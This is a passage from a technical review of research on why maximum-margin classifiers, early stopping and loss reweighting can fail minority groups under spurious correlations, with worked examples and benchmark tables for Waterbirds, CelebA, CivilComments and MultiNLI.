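Chaudhuri and colleagues attributed the harm to outliers in data with few features. A last layer usually has hundreds or thousands of features, so the maximum-margin classifier can also fail small groups by classifying most images by their background and fitting the few exceptions one at a time. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) worked out when it does this. The SVM finds the shortest w that gives every training example a score y(w·x) of at least 1, so it uses the background whenever that makes w shorter.

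### Memorising the exceptions

The model has one core feature, equal to the label plus normal noise, and one spurious feature, equal to the background (+1 or −1) plus its own noise. It has N more noise features that carry no information about the label or the background. Each example's noise features form a vector of length about σ. When N is much larger than the number of examples, these vectors are nearly at right angles.

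A classifier can then memorise an example. Adding a multiple of the example's noise vector to the weights can raise that example's score by any amount c while leaving all other training and test scores almost unchanged. This adds c²/σ² to ‖w‖².

Consider two ways of separating the data:

- **Use only the spurious feature.** If this feature has almost no noise, a weight of 1 gives every majority example a score of about 1 and every minority example a score of about −1. Each minority example then has to gain 2 through memorisation, so ‖w‖² is about 1 + 4m/σ², where m is the number of minority examples.
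- **Use only the core feature.** Its noise leaves some examples in every group with a score below 1. The classifier has to memorise a fixed share of all n examples, so ‖w‖² is at least a constant times n/σ².

The weight norm needed to fit the training data with the spurious feature grows with the number of minority examples, while the norm needed without it grows with the size of the whole dataset. When the minority is small enough, using the spurious feature requires a smaller norm.

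The actual maximum-margin classifier can combine the two features. The table below gives the model's solution for the Waterbirds training counts of 4,555 majority and 240 minority images. The core feature has noise of variance 1, the spurious feature has none, and σ² is small enough that memorisation accounts for most of the objective.

| Classifier | ‖w‖², in units of n/σ² | Majority error | Minority error |
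|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 0.46 | 16% | 16% |
| Spurious feature only | 0.19 | 0% | 100% |
| Maximum margin, using both | 0.14 | 0.3% | 79% |

All three classifiers label every training image correctly because the noise features let them fit the exceptions. The memorised noise does not help on new images, and the maximum-margin classifier gets most of the minority wrong. If the groups were equal in size, it would give the spurious feature no weight, and its error would be 16% in every group.

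Sagawa and colleagues proved a general version. Their Theorem 1 shows that, with high probability, the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 under these conditions:

- There are at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority example, and at least 100 minority examples.
- The core feature's noise has a variance of at least 1.
- The spurious feature's noise has a variance of at most 1/(16 log(100p)), where p is the number of majority examples.
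- σ² is at most p/360,000, and N is sufficiently large.

The second half of the theorem removes the noise features, so the data are no longer separable. It keeps the ratio of 2,000 to 1, sets the core variance to 1 and the spurious variance to 0, and lets the dataset grow. A logistic regression that gives each group the same total weight then has a worst-group error below 1/4. Reweighting works here because the background doesn't predict the label in the reweighted data. It doesn't help in the separable case, because the limit there doesn't depend on the loss weights.

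Together, the conditions for the first half require more than 200,000 examples and, at that size, a spurious feature that deviates from ±1 by only about 0.06. None of the four benchmarks is nearly as imbalanced as they require. But the effect also occurs under much weaker conditions. In the worked example, the minority error exceeds 50% once the minority makes up less than about 13% of the data.

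### What happened as models grew

In the same 2020 paper, Sagawa and colleagues varied model size on CelebA and Waterbirds. For CelebA, they trained whole networks of different widths. For Waterbirds, they passed images through a frozen ResNet-18, computed between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of the resulting features, and fitted a logistic regression to them. In both experiments, they reweighted the loss so that each group had the same total weight.

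| Dataset and model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smallest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, large networks | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, enough features to fit every image | 0% | 42.4% at best |

As the models grew, average error fell but worst-group error rose. Subsampling removed this conflict. A large CelebA network trained on a group-balanced 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the smallest network trained on all of the data with reweighting.

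Simulations with 3,000 examples, a tenth of them in the minority groups, gave better evidence about the cause. A small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while very large models levelled off near 55%. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious signal with noise, a large model did best. Large models also did better than every small one when the groups were equal in size.

The Waterbirds experiment closely resembles last-layer retraining, since it fits a linear classifier to frozen features. But the network had never been trained on Waterbirds, so its features may differ from those of a fine-tuned network. The fits also used a standard solver with a penalty of 10^(−9), so they came close to the maximum margin without reaching it.

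Under plain ERM, without reweighting, the worst-group error was about 44% on Waterbirds and over 50% on CelebA at every model size, including sizes too small to separate the data. So error on a small group can be just as high when there is no maximum-margin classifier. The large models mainly lost the benefit of reweighting.

### When the core feature is perfect

In the model above, the core feature is noisy, so even a classifier with unlimited data would put some weight on the background. Noise can't fully explain why classifiers rely on the background in images, where the bird determines the label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked why classifiers still fail when the core features predict every label perfectly.

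The toy version of Waterbirds, with its four groups at the corners of a square, has a perfect core feature, so its maximum-margin classifier ignores the background. The toy leaves out an effect that Nagarajan and colleagues found in real images. When they fitted maximum-margin classifiers to handwritten digits using only core features, larger samples required a longer weight vector. They didn't prove why, but they suspected that larger samples contain more hard examples, which are much like the outliers in Chaudhuri and colleagues' theory.

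A minority group has few examples, so a short vector can separate it. Let A be the length of the shortest vector of core weights that gives every training example a score of at least 1, and let M be the length needed for the minority alone. Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between M and A geometric skew.

Suppose the spurious feature is +1 or −1, and a classifier gives it a weight of 1 and adds twice the core classifier that separates the minority. Minority examples then score at least 2 − 1 = 1. Majority examples get 1 from the spurious feature, which is enough as long as the core part doesn't put them on the wrong side. Adding that requirement hardly changed M in the experiments. The combined weight vector has length √(1 + 4M²). If M is 3 and A is 20, this is 6.1, less than a third of the length required with the core features alone.

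The same numbers give a lower bound on how much the maximum-margin classifier relies on the spurious feature. If its spurious weight is s, the core features must supply a score of at least 1 − s on every example, which requires a weight vector of length at least (1 − s)A. The maximum-margin vector is no longer than 6.1, so s is at least 1 − 6.1/20, or about 0.70. Swapping the background of a majority image with a score of exactly 1 therefore lowers its score by 2s, to about −0.4 or lower, and the classifier gets the image wrong.

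s also has an upper limit, because on minority examples the core features have to overcome the spurious one and supply 1 + s, so (1 + s)M can't exceed A. If the minority is as hard to separate as the whole dataset, M equals A and s has to be zero. Strong imbalance matters in this argument only because it makes M small compared with A.

Nagarajan and colleagues tested this on MNIST, with the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. They turned each image into 50,000 random features, enough to make the data separable, and added one spurious feature equal to +100 or −100, with a magnitude about a tenth of the norm of the other features. They varied how often this feature agreed with the label in training, from 50% to 100% of the time, and made it always disagree in testing. The maximum-margin classifier's test accuracy fell steadily as the rate of agreement in training rose.

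This is a good test of the limit itself, because it doesn't depend on how close gradient descent gets to it. (Nagarajan and colleagues describe a separate "statistical skew" that comes from stopping gradient descent early.) But the spurious feature was artificial, and a test set in which it is always wrong is harsher than most real changes in data.

They also found a less obvious case, in which group membership had nothing to do with the label. They trained a ResNet to tell cats from dogs on images tinted blue, except for about 20 tinted green. Accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points when every test image was green. They argued that the difference between the blue and green channels is a picture of the animal, with its sign reversed in green images, so a classifier can use that picture for nearly the whole training set and memorise the rest. The argument is informal, since the theory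 covers linear classifiers and this was a deep network.

### More examples than features

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a linear classifier can fail in the same way with fewer features than examples, so these failures do not require too many features.

Puli and colleagues generated 1,000 examples with 300 features. One feature was the label itself, +1 or −1. Another was a spurious feature equal to +10 or −10, which agreed with the label 90% of the time. The remaining 298 were random noise. After 50,000 passes through the data, the training loss was about 10^(−9) and the classifier got every training example right. When they reversed the correlation, so that the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time, accuracy was below 40%. Test accuracy was about 90% where the spurious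 feature agreed with the label and about 30% where it disagreed.

A classifier that used only the core feature would be right every time, but it would need a weight of 1. The spurious feature is ten times larger, so it gives the same score with a weight of 0.1. In a larger case with 20,000 examples, 10 exceptions and 10,000 noise features of variance 1, using the core feature alone gives ‖w‖² = 1. If the classifier uses the spurious feature instead, that feature contributes about 0.01 to ‖w‖², and memorising the 10 exceptions contributes about 0.004. The noise vectors overlap slightly, so the weights have to be somewhat larger than these figures imply, but the total stays below 0.03.

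The theorem in the paper covers data of this kind, with n examples, d features, k exceptions and a spurious feature equal to +B or −B. The conditions are:

- n is large enough, and there is at least one exception but fewer than n/10.
- d is at least a constant times k log(3n).
- B is larger than a constant times √(d/k).

With probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), the spurious feature then contributes more to the maximum-margin classifier's score than the core feature does. Accuracy on new minority examples is at most 50%. This can happen with d smaller than n if there are few enough exceptions.

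However, the theorem may not cover the paper's own experiment. With about 100 exceptions among 1,000 examples, k log(3n) is about 800. Three hundred features would be enough only if the first constant were below 0.37. The experiment is still evidence of the effect, but it doesn't confirm that the theorem identifies where the effect begins.

### Asking for equal margins

Puli and colleagues argue that the fault lies in the SVM's constraint, which requires every score to be at least 1 but allows some to be much larger. A classifier that relies on the spurious feature gives large scores to the majority and barely fits the minority, while one that relies on a perfect core feature gives every example the same score.

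They proved that, in their model with fewer features than examples, requiring all scores to be equal forces the classifier to use only the core feature, because there are more equations than unknowns. The core-only classifier satisfies all the equations, and with random noise features no other classifier can.

To encourage equal scores, they designed what they call margin-control losses, which fall until the score reaches some target and rise beyond it. The simplest adds a multiple of the squared score to the logistic loss. They trained whole networks with four such losses and compared them with ordinary training. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with a range across the four losses. For the last two columns, they tuned the methods without group labels.

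| Dataset | ERM | Margin control | ERM, no group labels | Margin control, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

Every margin-control loss beat ERM on every dataset in both settings, which is impressive even with only two training runs per result. It is less clear whether equal margins caused the improvement. A loss that penalises large scores also keeps the weights small, as stronger weight decay or shorter training would, so the results would look the same if margin control were working as a form of weight decay. Puli and colleagues' best ERM run on CelebA peaked at epoch 13, with a loss near 0.4 in both the majority and minority groups. They suggest that a high learning rate and strong weight decay controlled the margins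 in that run too.

The uniqueness proof also doesn't apply when there are more features than examples, as in Hill and colleagues' Waterbirds held-out set. Infinitely many linear classifiers have the same score as one another on every image in that set, including some that use the background heavily.

### The margin depends on the scale of the features

The factor B matters because all weights count equally in ‖w‖, whatever the units of the features. Rescaling a feature can therefore change the maximum-margin boundary, even though it adds no information.

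Holstege and colleagues made this precise for a whole set of correlated features. They centred the features and rewrote them as uncorrelated directions, each divided by its standard deviation. This is called whitening. If λ_k is the variance along direction k and v_k is the weight on the whitened version of it, then

‖w‖² = Σ_k v_k²/λ_k.

For the same v_k, a direction with a variance of 100 therefore adds 1/100 as much to the SVM's objective as a direction with a variance of 1. Fitting the SVM to whitened features removes this difference, since it then minimises Σ_k v_k².

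Whitening can also make the margins equal. On centred data, Σ_k v_k² is proportional to the average squared score, so the whitened SVM minimises that average while keeping every score at least 1. If the classes are equal in size, the examples are independent, and there are no more examples than features, it can give every training example a score of exactly 1. It then matches the shortest least-squares fit to the labels.

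Whitening removes the advantage a spurious feature gets from being large, but the classifier can still rely on that feature when the core feature is noisy, because it helps predict the label. Holstege and colleagues proved what the whitened classifier converges to in a model much like the one Sagawa and colleagues used, with more noise features than examples. Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time and is as noisy as the core feature. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, their formula gives the spurious feature only 2% as much influence on the score as the core feature, however large its original scale. With a standard deviation of 1, it has 59% as much.

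In September 2026, Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on the final-layer features of fine-tuned networks, using class-balanced logistic regression. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over the raw features, averaged over ten networks. It also helped significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. For MultiNLI, they suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance feature, and that some sentence pairs can't be classified without them.

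They also measured how much each classifier relied on high-variance directions. Classifiers fitted to raw features relied on them heavily, and whitening greatly reduced this reliance. This supports the scale explanation, at least for the two image datasets. Standardisation, which gives each feature a variance of 1 but leaves the correlations in place, also reduced this reliance. But on Waterbirds it did 23.6 points worse than whitening, and so about 10 points worse than using the raw features. Relying less on high-variance directions evidently isn't enough by itself.

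The experiment also did not reach the maximum-margin limit, because its classifiers had an ℓ2 penalty chosen on validation data. The main comparison fitted them to training features instead of a held-out set. An ℓ2 penalty favours large features, as the SVM does, so the results are direct evidence about the effect of favouring large features but only indirect evidence about maximising the margin.

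Whitening before DFR, which does use held-out data, improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on the other two datasets. This study's Waterbirds validation set had only 13 waterbirds on land, so a group-balanced sample contained at most 52 images, compared with 532 in the original version of DFR. With so few images, large features could matter even though the groups were equal in size.

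### Which benchmarks meet the conditions?

A defender of the maximum margin can reply that these are constructed examples. They need strong imbalance and a spurious feature that is much cleaner or much larger than the core feature. They also need separable data. The Waterbirds held-out set is almost certainly separable, CelebA's may be, and the other two probably aren't. The table shows how much of each benchmark the spurious feature could fit. The group counts for CelebA and MultiNLI come from Holstege and colleagues.

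| Dataset | Could the spurious feature fit nearly all the examples? |
|---|---|
| Waterbirds | yes, the background matches 95% of the birds |
| CelebA | only among men, 98% of whom are not blond |
| CivilComments | no, most comments are neutral with or without an identity |
| MultiNLI | no, 93% of the pairs have no negation word |

Waterbirds is the best match. Its imbalance of 19 to 1 is far below the 2,000 to 1 in Theorem 1, but the worked example also had an imbalance of 19 to 1, and its minority error was 79%. That error depends heavily on how noisy the core feature is, so the next table repeats the calculation with cleaner core features.

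| Error using only the core feature | Minority error of the maximum-margin classifier |
|---|---|
| 16% | 79% |
| 7% | 33% |
| 2.3% | 10% |

The middle row is the most relevant, because DFR's worst-group error on Waterbirds is about 7%. An error of 33% would be a serious failure. The calculation assumes a noiseless background feature and unlimited room for memorisation, but the real held-out set has about two features per image, and no one has measured how cleanly those features encode the background. Harm is therefore plausible on Waterbirds, but the 33% is not a forecast.

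CelebA only partly meets the conditions. Gender is a good shortcut for men, since a classifier that labels every man as not blond has to memorise only the 2% who are blond. It is a poor shortcut for women, about a quarter of whom are blond, so the classifier has to learn something about hair. What it learns should carry over to men to some extent. The 2020 result on large CelebA networks shows that severe harm can still happen, but those networks learned their own features and could fit every image.

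On MultiNLI, a negation word can help classify only a few examples, because most pairs don't contain one. Among the pairs that do, 76% are contradictions, which is a much weaker correlation than in Waterbirds. CivilComments doesn't fit these models any better. Some of its comments have ambiguous labels, so it may not have a core feature that predicts every label. If neither held-out set is separable, maximising the margin can't be what harms their small groups.

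When the groups are balanced, as in DFR, a classifier that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise as many examples as the feature predicts correctly, so the feature loses most of its advantage. The "free lunch" experiment balanced only the classes, so on Waterbirds it kept the group imbalance that makes maximising the margin risky.

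## What does stopping short of the limit do to small groups?

Gradient descent only approaches the maximum-margin classifier. Hill and colleagues found their retrained layers still short of it after ten times the usual number of steps, so a small group's accuracy also depends on the classifiers that training passes through on the way. Nagarajan and colleagues showed that these intermediate classifiers can rely on the spurious feature even when the limit does not. They called this statistical skew, to distinguish it from geometric skew, which makes the limit itself rely on that feature.

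### A fair limit and an unfair path

Their simplest dataset has only four distinct points. The core feature equals the label y, and the spurious feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The toy version of Waterbirds is an example, with p close to 0.95. If both groups are present, the maximum-margin classifier gives the spurious feature no weight.

Start both weights at zero and train with the exponential loss and infinitely small steps. The majority's score is then w_core + w_sp and the minority's is w_core − w_sp. Each group's score grows at a rate that depends only on that score and on the group's share of the data, so the two equations can be solved separately:

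w_core + w_sp = ln(1 + 2pt)

w_core − w_sp = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

Here t is training time, or the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

These formulas come from the paper, but the numbers in this example do not. With p = 0.95, the two scores are ln(1 + 1.9t) and ln(1 + 0.1t). Suppose the core feature of new images also has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The classifier then gets a minority image wrong whenever the noise lowers its core feature by more than 1 − r, where r is the ratio w_sp/w_core.

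| Time t | Core weight | Spurious weight | Ratio r | Minority error | Majority error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.62 | 23% | 0.06% |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 | 10.5% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 6.08 | 1.47 | 0.24 | 6.5% | 0.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 26.80 | 1.47 | 0.05 | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| limit | infinite | 1.47 | 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

If the groups are equal in size, both scores are ln(1 + t), and the spurious weight is always zero. The error is 2.3% in both groups from the first step. Training on the imbalanced data leads to the same limit, but even at t = 1 trillion the minority's error is higher than after a single step on balanced data.

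Group imbalance harms the classifier early in training. At zero weights, every example has the same influence on the gradient, so the first step follows the average example, which is (1, 0.9). This step gives the background nine-tenths as much weight as the bird, the same ratio as in the classifier built on collapsed class means. The spurious weight then rises until the few minority examples, whose losses are by then much larger, balance the many majority examples in the gradient. The spurious weight settles at 1.47, as in the toy version of Waterbirds, and its effect shrinks only as the core weight slowly grows.

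Average accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop. If new images have the same 95/5 mix as the training data, the average error in this example is lowest near t = 100, at 0.8%. The minority's error is then 10.5%, more than four times its value in the limit. Further training raises the average error because the background is useful for 95% of the images.

A real retraining run is hard to place in the table because its position depends on the scale of the features. The long run by Hill and colleagues on Waterbirds used a learning rate of 0.001 and, by the earlier estimate, about 30,000 steps, which gives t = 30. At that point the ratio is 0.49 and the minority's error is 15%. If every feature were ten times larger, training would be a hundred times faster, and the same run would correspond to t = 3,000, with a ratio of 0.20 and an error of 5.6%. Real features also differ in scale, so no single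 value of t describes the whole layer.

### How general the effect is

Nagarajan and colleagues extended the result to any number of core features. Their theorem requires the core features to separate the classes perfectly and to have the same distribution in the majority and the minority of the training set. The spurious feature takes two values, +B and −B, and is independent of the core features once the label is known. For exponential loss, a start at zero and large enough t, the spurious part of an example's score divided by the core part lies between

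a₁ · ln[(c + p)/(c + √(p(1 − p)))] / (M ln(t + 1)) and a₂ · ln[p/(1 − p)] / ln(t + 1).

Here a₁ and a₂ are constants, M is the highest score that the maximum-margin classifier gives any training example when the lowest score is 1, and c is 2(2M − 1)/B². Both bounds are zero when p is one half. For any larger p, the lower bound is positive at every finite time, so the classifier still uses the spurious feature however long it trains.

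The upper bound grows slowly as the data become more imbalanced. Raising p from 95% to 99.5% makes the minority ten times rarer but increases ln(p/(1 − p)) only from 2.9 to 5.3.

Duplicating training examples cannot change a maximum-margin classifier, so they used duplicates to isolate the effect in neural networks. They took 30,000 handwritten digits and made two versions of each, one with an extra image channel that agreed with the label and one with a channel that disagreed. They then duplicated the first kind until it outnumbered the second 10 to 1. A network trained on this enlarged set relied more on the extra channel than one trained on the balanced set, and did worse when the channel changed at test time. If both networks trained for the same number of epochs, the first took 5.5 times as many steps, so the difference can't be due to it having had less training.

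A similar experiment on CIFAR-10, with coloured lines as the spurious feature, gave the same result. Even the network trained on balanced data was not fully robust in that experiment, and Nagarajan and colleagues suspected that networks also fail for reasons the linear theory leaves out.

Their experiment on health survey data is closer to last-layer retraining, because it fits a linear classifier to 20 fixed features. The task was to separate people with lower and higher levels of obesity, and the spurious feature was whether they used public transport. Both groups had the same number of distinct people, but duplicates raised the majority's share to 75% or 85% of 500 examples. The classifier trained for 10,000 epochs, far more than it needed to fit every example. Its weight on public transport moved very slowly toward a limit near zero, and more slowly at 85% than at 75%.

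The limit itself can also be unfair on the same data. With 581 distinct people in the majority and only 10 in the minority, the maximum-margin classifier was right for 99.5% of new people who fitted the public-transport pattern and 57.2% of those who didn't, and training for longer would not have closed that gap.

Nagarajan and colleagues suggest weight decay as a remedy for statistical skew because it speeds up convergence. But as the toy version of Waterbirds showed, the solution with weight decay still relies on the background unless the decay is extremely weak, and then convergence is slow again.

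### Stronger spurious features

When the spurious feature is larger than the core feature, the early part of training can be much worse. If it equals +B or −B in the four-point dataset, a minority example's score after the first small step is proportional to

1 − (2p − 1)B².

With p = 0.95, this is negative for any B above 1.05. In that case, training first misclassifies every minority example and corrects the errors later.

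Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition of the same form for very wide neural networks, using an approximation that treats the network as nearly linear in its weights. If the spurious feature's strength times (2p − 1) exceeds the core feature's strength, the expected score of every minority example is negative for some initial period, whose length they don't estimate. On Waterbirds, they gave a ResNet-50 the birds and the backgrounds of its training images separately. For landbirds on land, its scores for the backgrounds settled much earlier in training than its scores for the birds.

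*Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) proves a similar result for a small convolutional network. In the first phase of training, the network learns the spurious feature quickly and barely learns the core one, so its accuracy equals the fraction of the data in the majority group.

Both papers study networks that are still learning their features. A retrained last layer starts with good core features, so it should have less to learn. It still has to learn how much weight to give them, and on imbalanced data the first gradient steps favour whichever features predict the majority's labels.

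### When stopping early helps

In all these examples, the core feature always matches the label on the training data. When labels are noisy, a classifier that fits every training example also fits the labeling errors, and stopping training earlier can give a better classifier.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied this case with normally distributed features and labels from a logistic model random enough that even the best classifier makes mistakes. There are at least as many features as training examples, so the training data are separable even though the population isn't.

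With a well-chosen stopping time, the average logistic loss on new data provably approaches the best possible value as the sample grows, and the predicted probabilities approach the true ones. If training continues forever, the growing weights drive the loss on new data to infinity, and the probabilities stay wrong by at least a fixed amount.

The error rate ignores the size of the weights, so it needs a separate argument. For one class of problems, Wu and colleagues showed that every classifier that fits the training set perfectly has an error rate above the best possible by at least a constant times

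1/√(ln n),

where n is the number of examples and the confidence level is fixed. To halve this bound, a sample of 1,000 would have to grow to a trillion. Under fairly weak conditions, early stopping reaches the same accuracy with a number of examples that grows only as a power of the accuracy required.

The Waterbirds held-out set has 959 images and 2,048 features, close to the 1,000 examples and 2,000 features in their simulation. In that simulation, both the loss and the error rate were lowest partway through training and rose as the classifier began to fit every example. But the lower bound on the error rate requires more than n ln n features, which would be over 6,500 for Waterbirds. Some Waterbirds labels are wrong, but perhaps not as many as the theorem assumes.

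The theory also doesn't provide a usable stopping rule. In the proofs, training stops when the training loss falls to that of the true weights, or of a simplified version of them, but nobody knows these weights in practice. The theorems are best read as describing what a well-tuned stopping time can achieve.

Wu and colleagues also compared early stopping with an ℓ2 penalty. If the penalty strength is 1/t, the two classifiers point within 45 degrees of each other at every stage of training. We can't conclude much about small groups from this bound, because in the four-point dataset a classifier that ignores the background is 45 degrees from one that gives it as much weight as the bird.

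More importantly, all these results are about average performance. The four-point example shows that the stopping time that gives the best average performance can be much too early for the minority.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, give a linear example in which stopping early helps the minority itself. The core feature separates the classes almost perfectly, the spurious feature is four times larger and has a correlation of 0.8 with the label, and 1,200 noise features make memorisation easy. They trained on batches that drew equally from every group. The classifier reached good accuracy on the worst group, but that accuracy fell as training continued. Balanced sampling removes the early benefit of using the spurious feature, but it doesn't change the limiting classifier, which relies on that feature and memorises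 the exceptions.

### Early stopping on the benchmarks

Real networks often benefit from stopping early. Sagawa and colleagues (2019) found that training to minimize the worst group's loss failed on its own, because a network that fits every training example has near-zero training loss in every group. Adding early stopping or a strong ℓ2 penalty raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on one text and two image tasks.

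Idrissi and colleagues compared several methods on the four standard benchmarks. They tuned each method on worst-group accuracy, then repeated the selection using only runs with weak weight decay and no early stopping. In a separate comparison, they selected from all the runs on average accuracy. The table shows averages over the four datasets, with losses in percentage points.

| Method | Best worst-group accuracy | Loss without early stopping or strong weight decay | Loss when selected on average accuracy |
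|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 9.4 | 15.6 |
| Sampling all groups equally | 78.4% | 12.0 | 17.2 |
| Subsampling to equal groups | 78.8% | 1.5 | 10.4 |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | 80.5% | 10.3 | 14.9 |

Without early stopping, subsampling did almost as well, while the other methods lost about ten points. This is what one would expect of subsampling if equal groups make both the path and the limit fairer. The experiment changed early stopping and weight decay together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The change also left fewer runs to choose from, which would lower the best score somewhat, but subsampling's small loss suggests this effect was minor.

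The last column shows the losses from tuning for the wrong goal. They come from the choice of learning rate and other settings as well as the stopping time, but they are larger than the losses from removing early stopping and strong weight decay.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, saw an even sharper decline. They fine-tuned whole networks on CelebA and CivilComments, balancing the classes by either drawing the rarer class more often or giving it more weight in the loss. Worst-group accuracy collapsed during training and ended no better than without class balancing. They trained on CelebA for about three times as many steps as usual, and stopping at a well-tuned time appeared to prevent much of the decline.

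LaBonte and colleagues think the networks overfitted the smallest group within the rarer class, such as blond men, because training repeated those few examples so often. This is plausible, since discarding examples from the larger class avoided the collapse on both datasets. But they didn't test the explanation directly.

All of these experiments trained whole networks, so the decline could come from changes in the features as well as in the last layer. The long retraining runs by Hill and colleagues kept the features fixed, but the paper reports only how far the weights were from the SVM, not how worst-group accuracy changed during retraining.

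### Whether to keep training

More training steps help a small group when the limit is fair to it but earlier classifiers are not, and hurt it when the limit is unfair and an earlier classifier was fairer. If both the early classifiers and the limit are unfair, the best stopping point may lie in between, after the core weight has grown larger than the early bias but before the classifier has memorised the exceptions.

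The stopping time should matter relatively little for a group-balanced held-out set, as in DFR, although noisy labels can still make it worth tuning. Its effect is harder to judge for an imbalanced set like the Waterbirds one used by Hill and colleagues, because the early steps favour the background and the limit may too. An engineer with group labels for some validation data can track worst-group accuracy during training and keep the classifier that scores best on it. Without those labels, average accuracy can favour stopping when worst-group accuracy is poor.

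## Does giving minority examples more weight still work near the limit?

An engineer can multiply the loss of each minority example by a constant instead of discarding majority examples. The usual choice is inverse group frequency, which gives every group the same total weight. On separable data, this reweighting doesn't change the classifier that gradient descent eventually approaches, but it can greatly change the classifiers earlier in training. How well it works on a retrained last layer therefore depends on how close training gets to the limit.

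### Why the weights cancel out

For large scores, the logistic loss is close to e^(−u), where u is the example's score multiplied by its label. Multiplying this by a weight c is the same as lowering the score:

c·e^(−u) = e^(−(u − log c)).

Giving an example a weight of 27 lowers its score by log 27, or 3.3. That is a large change when scores are near 5 but a very small one when they are near 500, and on separable data the scores grow without limit. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a shorter argument for whole-number weights. A weight of 27 is equivalent to 27 copies of the example, and copies don't move the maximum-margin boundary.

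Suppose there is one feature, with a majority example at −1 and a minority example at +1. The score is wx + b, and the maximum-margin boundary is at 0. If the minority example has weight c, the exponential loss and infinitely small steps from zero give

w + b = ln(1 + 2ct)

w − b = ln(1 + 2t).

The boundary is at −b/w. With a minority weight of c = 27, it is at −0.35 at time t = 10, which gives the minority example much more room than the majority one. It moves to −0.18 by t = 1,000 and −0.10 by t = 1,000,000. The intercept b settles at half of log c while w keeps growing, so the effect of c fades like 1/log t. To hold the boundary in place, the engineer would have to square c every time w doubled.

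Subsampling can move the limit itself, as in the theorems of Chaudhuri and colleagues. If subsampling discards the majority example at −1 and the next closest is at −2, the limiting boundary moves to −0.5.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that any fixed positive weights leave the maximum-margin direction and the 1/log t rate unchanged, and affect only the constant in front of the rate. Their bound is smallest when each example's weight matches its share in the maximum-margin solution, so weighting the support vectors heavily should speed up convergence. In practice, nobody knows these shares before solving the SVM.

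On data that are not separable, example weights permanently affect the classifier. In the earlier example with three positive examples and one negative example at (0, 1), the classifier's second coefficient settled at log 3. Giving the negative example a weight of 3 brings that coefficient to zero, and it stays there with further training.

### The effect in large networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, looked for the same fading in deep networks. They trained a convolutional network on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs from CIFAR-10, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, most of the weights made no visible difference. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image,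 compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random seed. (The comparison is not quite fair, because each of the 17 predictions was already a majority vote over nine seeds.)

The effect of the weights could take a long time to fade. Engineers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but on a paraphrase recognition task, its predictions under the most extreme weights took over 100 epochs to stabilise. Subsampling one class did change the final predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate didn't change them back.

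An ℓ2 penalty restored some of the effect of weighting the examples, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not. This fits the theory, because only the penalty stops the network's weights from growing. Batch normalisation, which rescales features inside the network, also preserved some of the effect, and Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain why. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found the same for the penalty and dropout, except that the penalty helped only when the training classes were balanced.

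Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the theory to weights that change during training, as in group distributionally robust optimisation. For a linear classifier with the logistic loss, the limit is still the maximum-margin classifier if each weight converges to a positive number and the examples are linearly independent. Examples can't be linearly independent if they outnumber the features, so the theorem could apply to the Waterbirds held-out set but not to the other three.

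They found a similar result for the squared loss, which has a finite solution. Every gradient step adds a combination of the training examples to the classifier's weights. When the examples are linearly independent, only one classifier reachable in this way fits all the labels exactly. If the training error goes to zero, training therefore ends at that classifier, whatever the loss weights. In a demonstration with five images of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1, ERM, fixed reweighting and group distributionally robust optimisation all reached the same classifier weights. A weak ℓ2 penalty made no difference. With a penalty 100 times stronger, the three methods reached different weights, but the classifiers no longer fitted the training labels exactly.

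The paper's title is too strong as practical advice, because the theorems describe training that never stops. In Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, group distributionally robust optimisation clearly beat ERM with well-tuned early stopping and weight decay.

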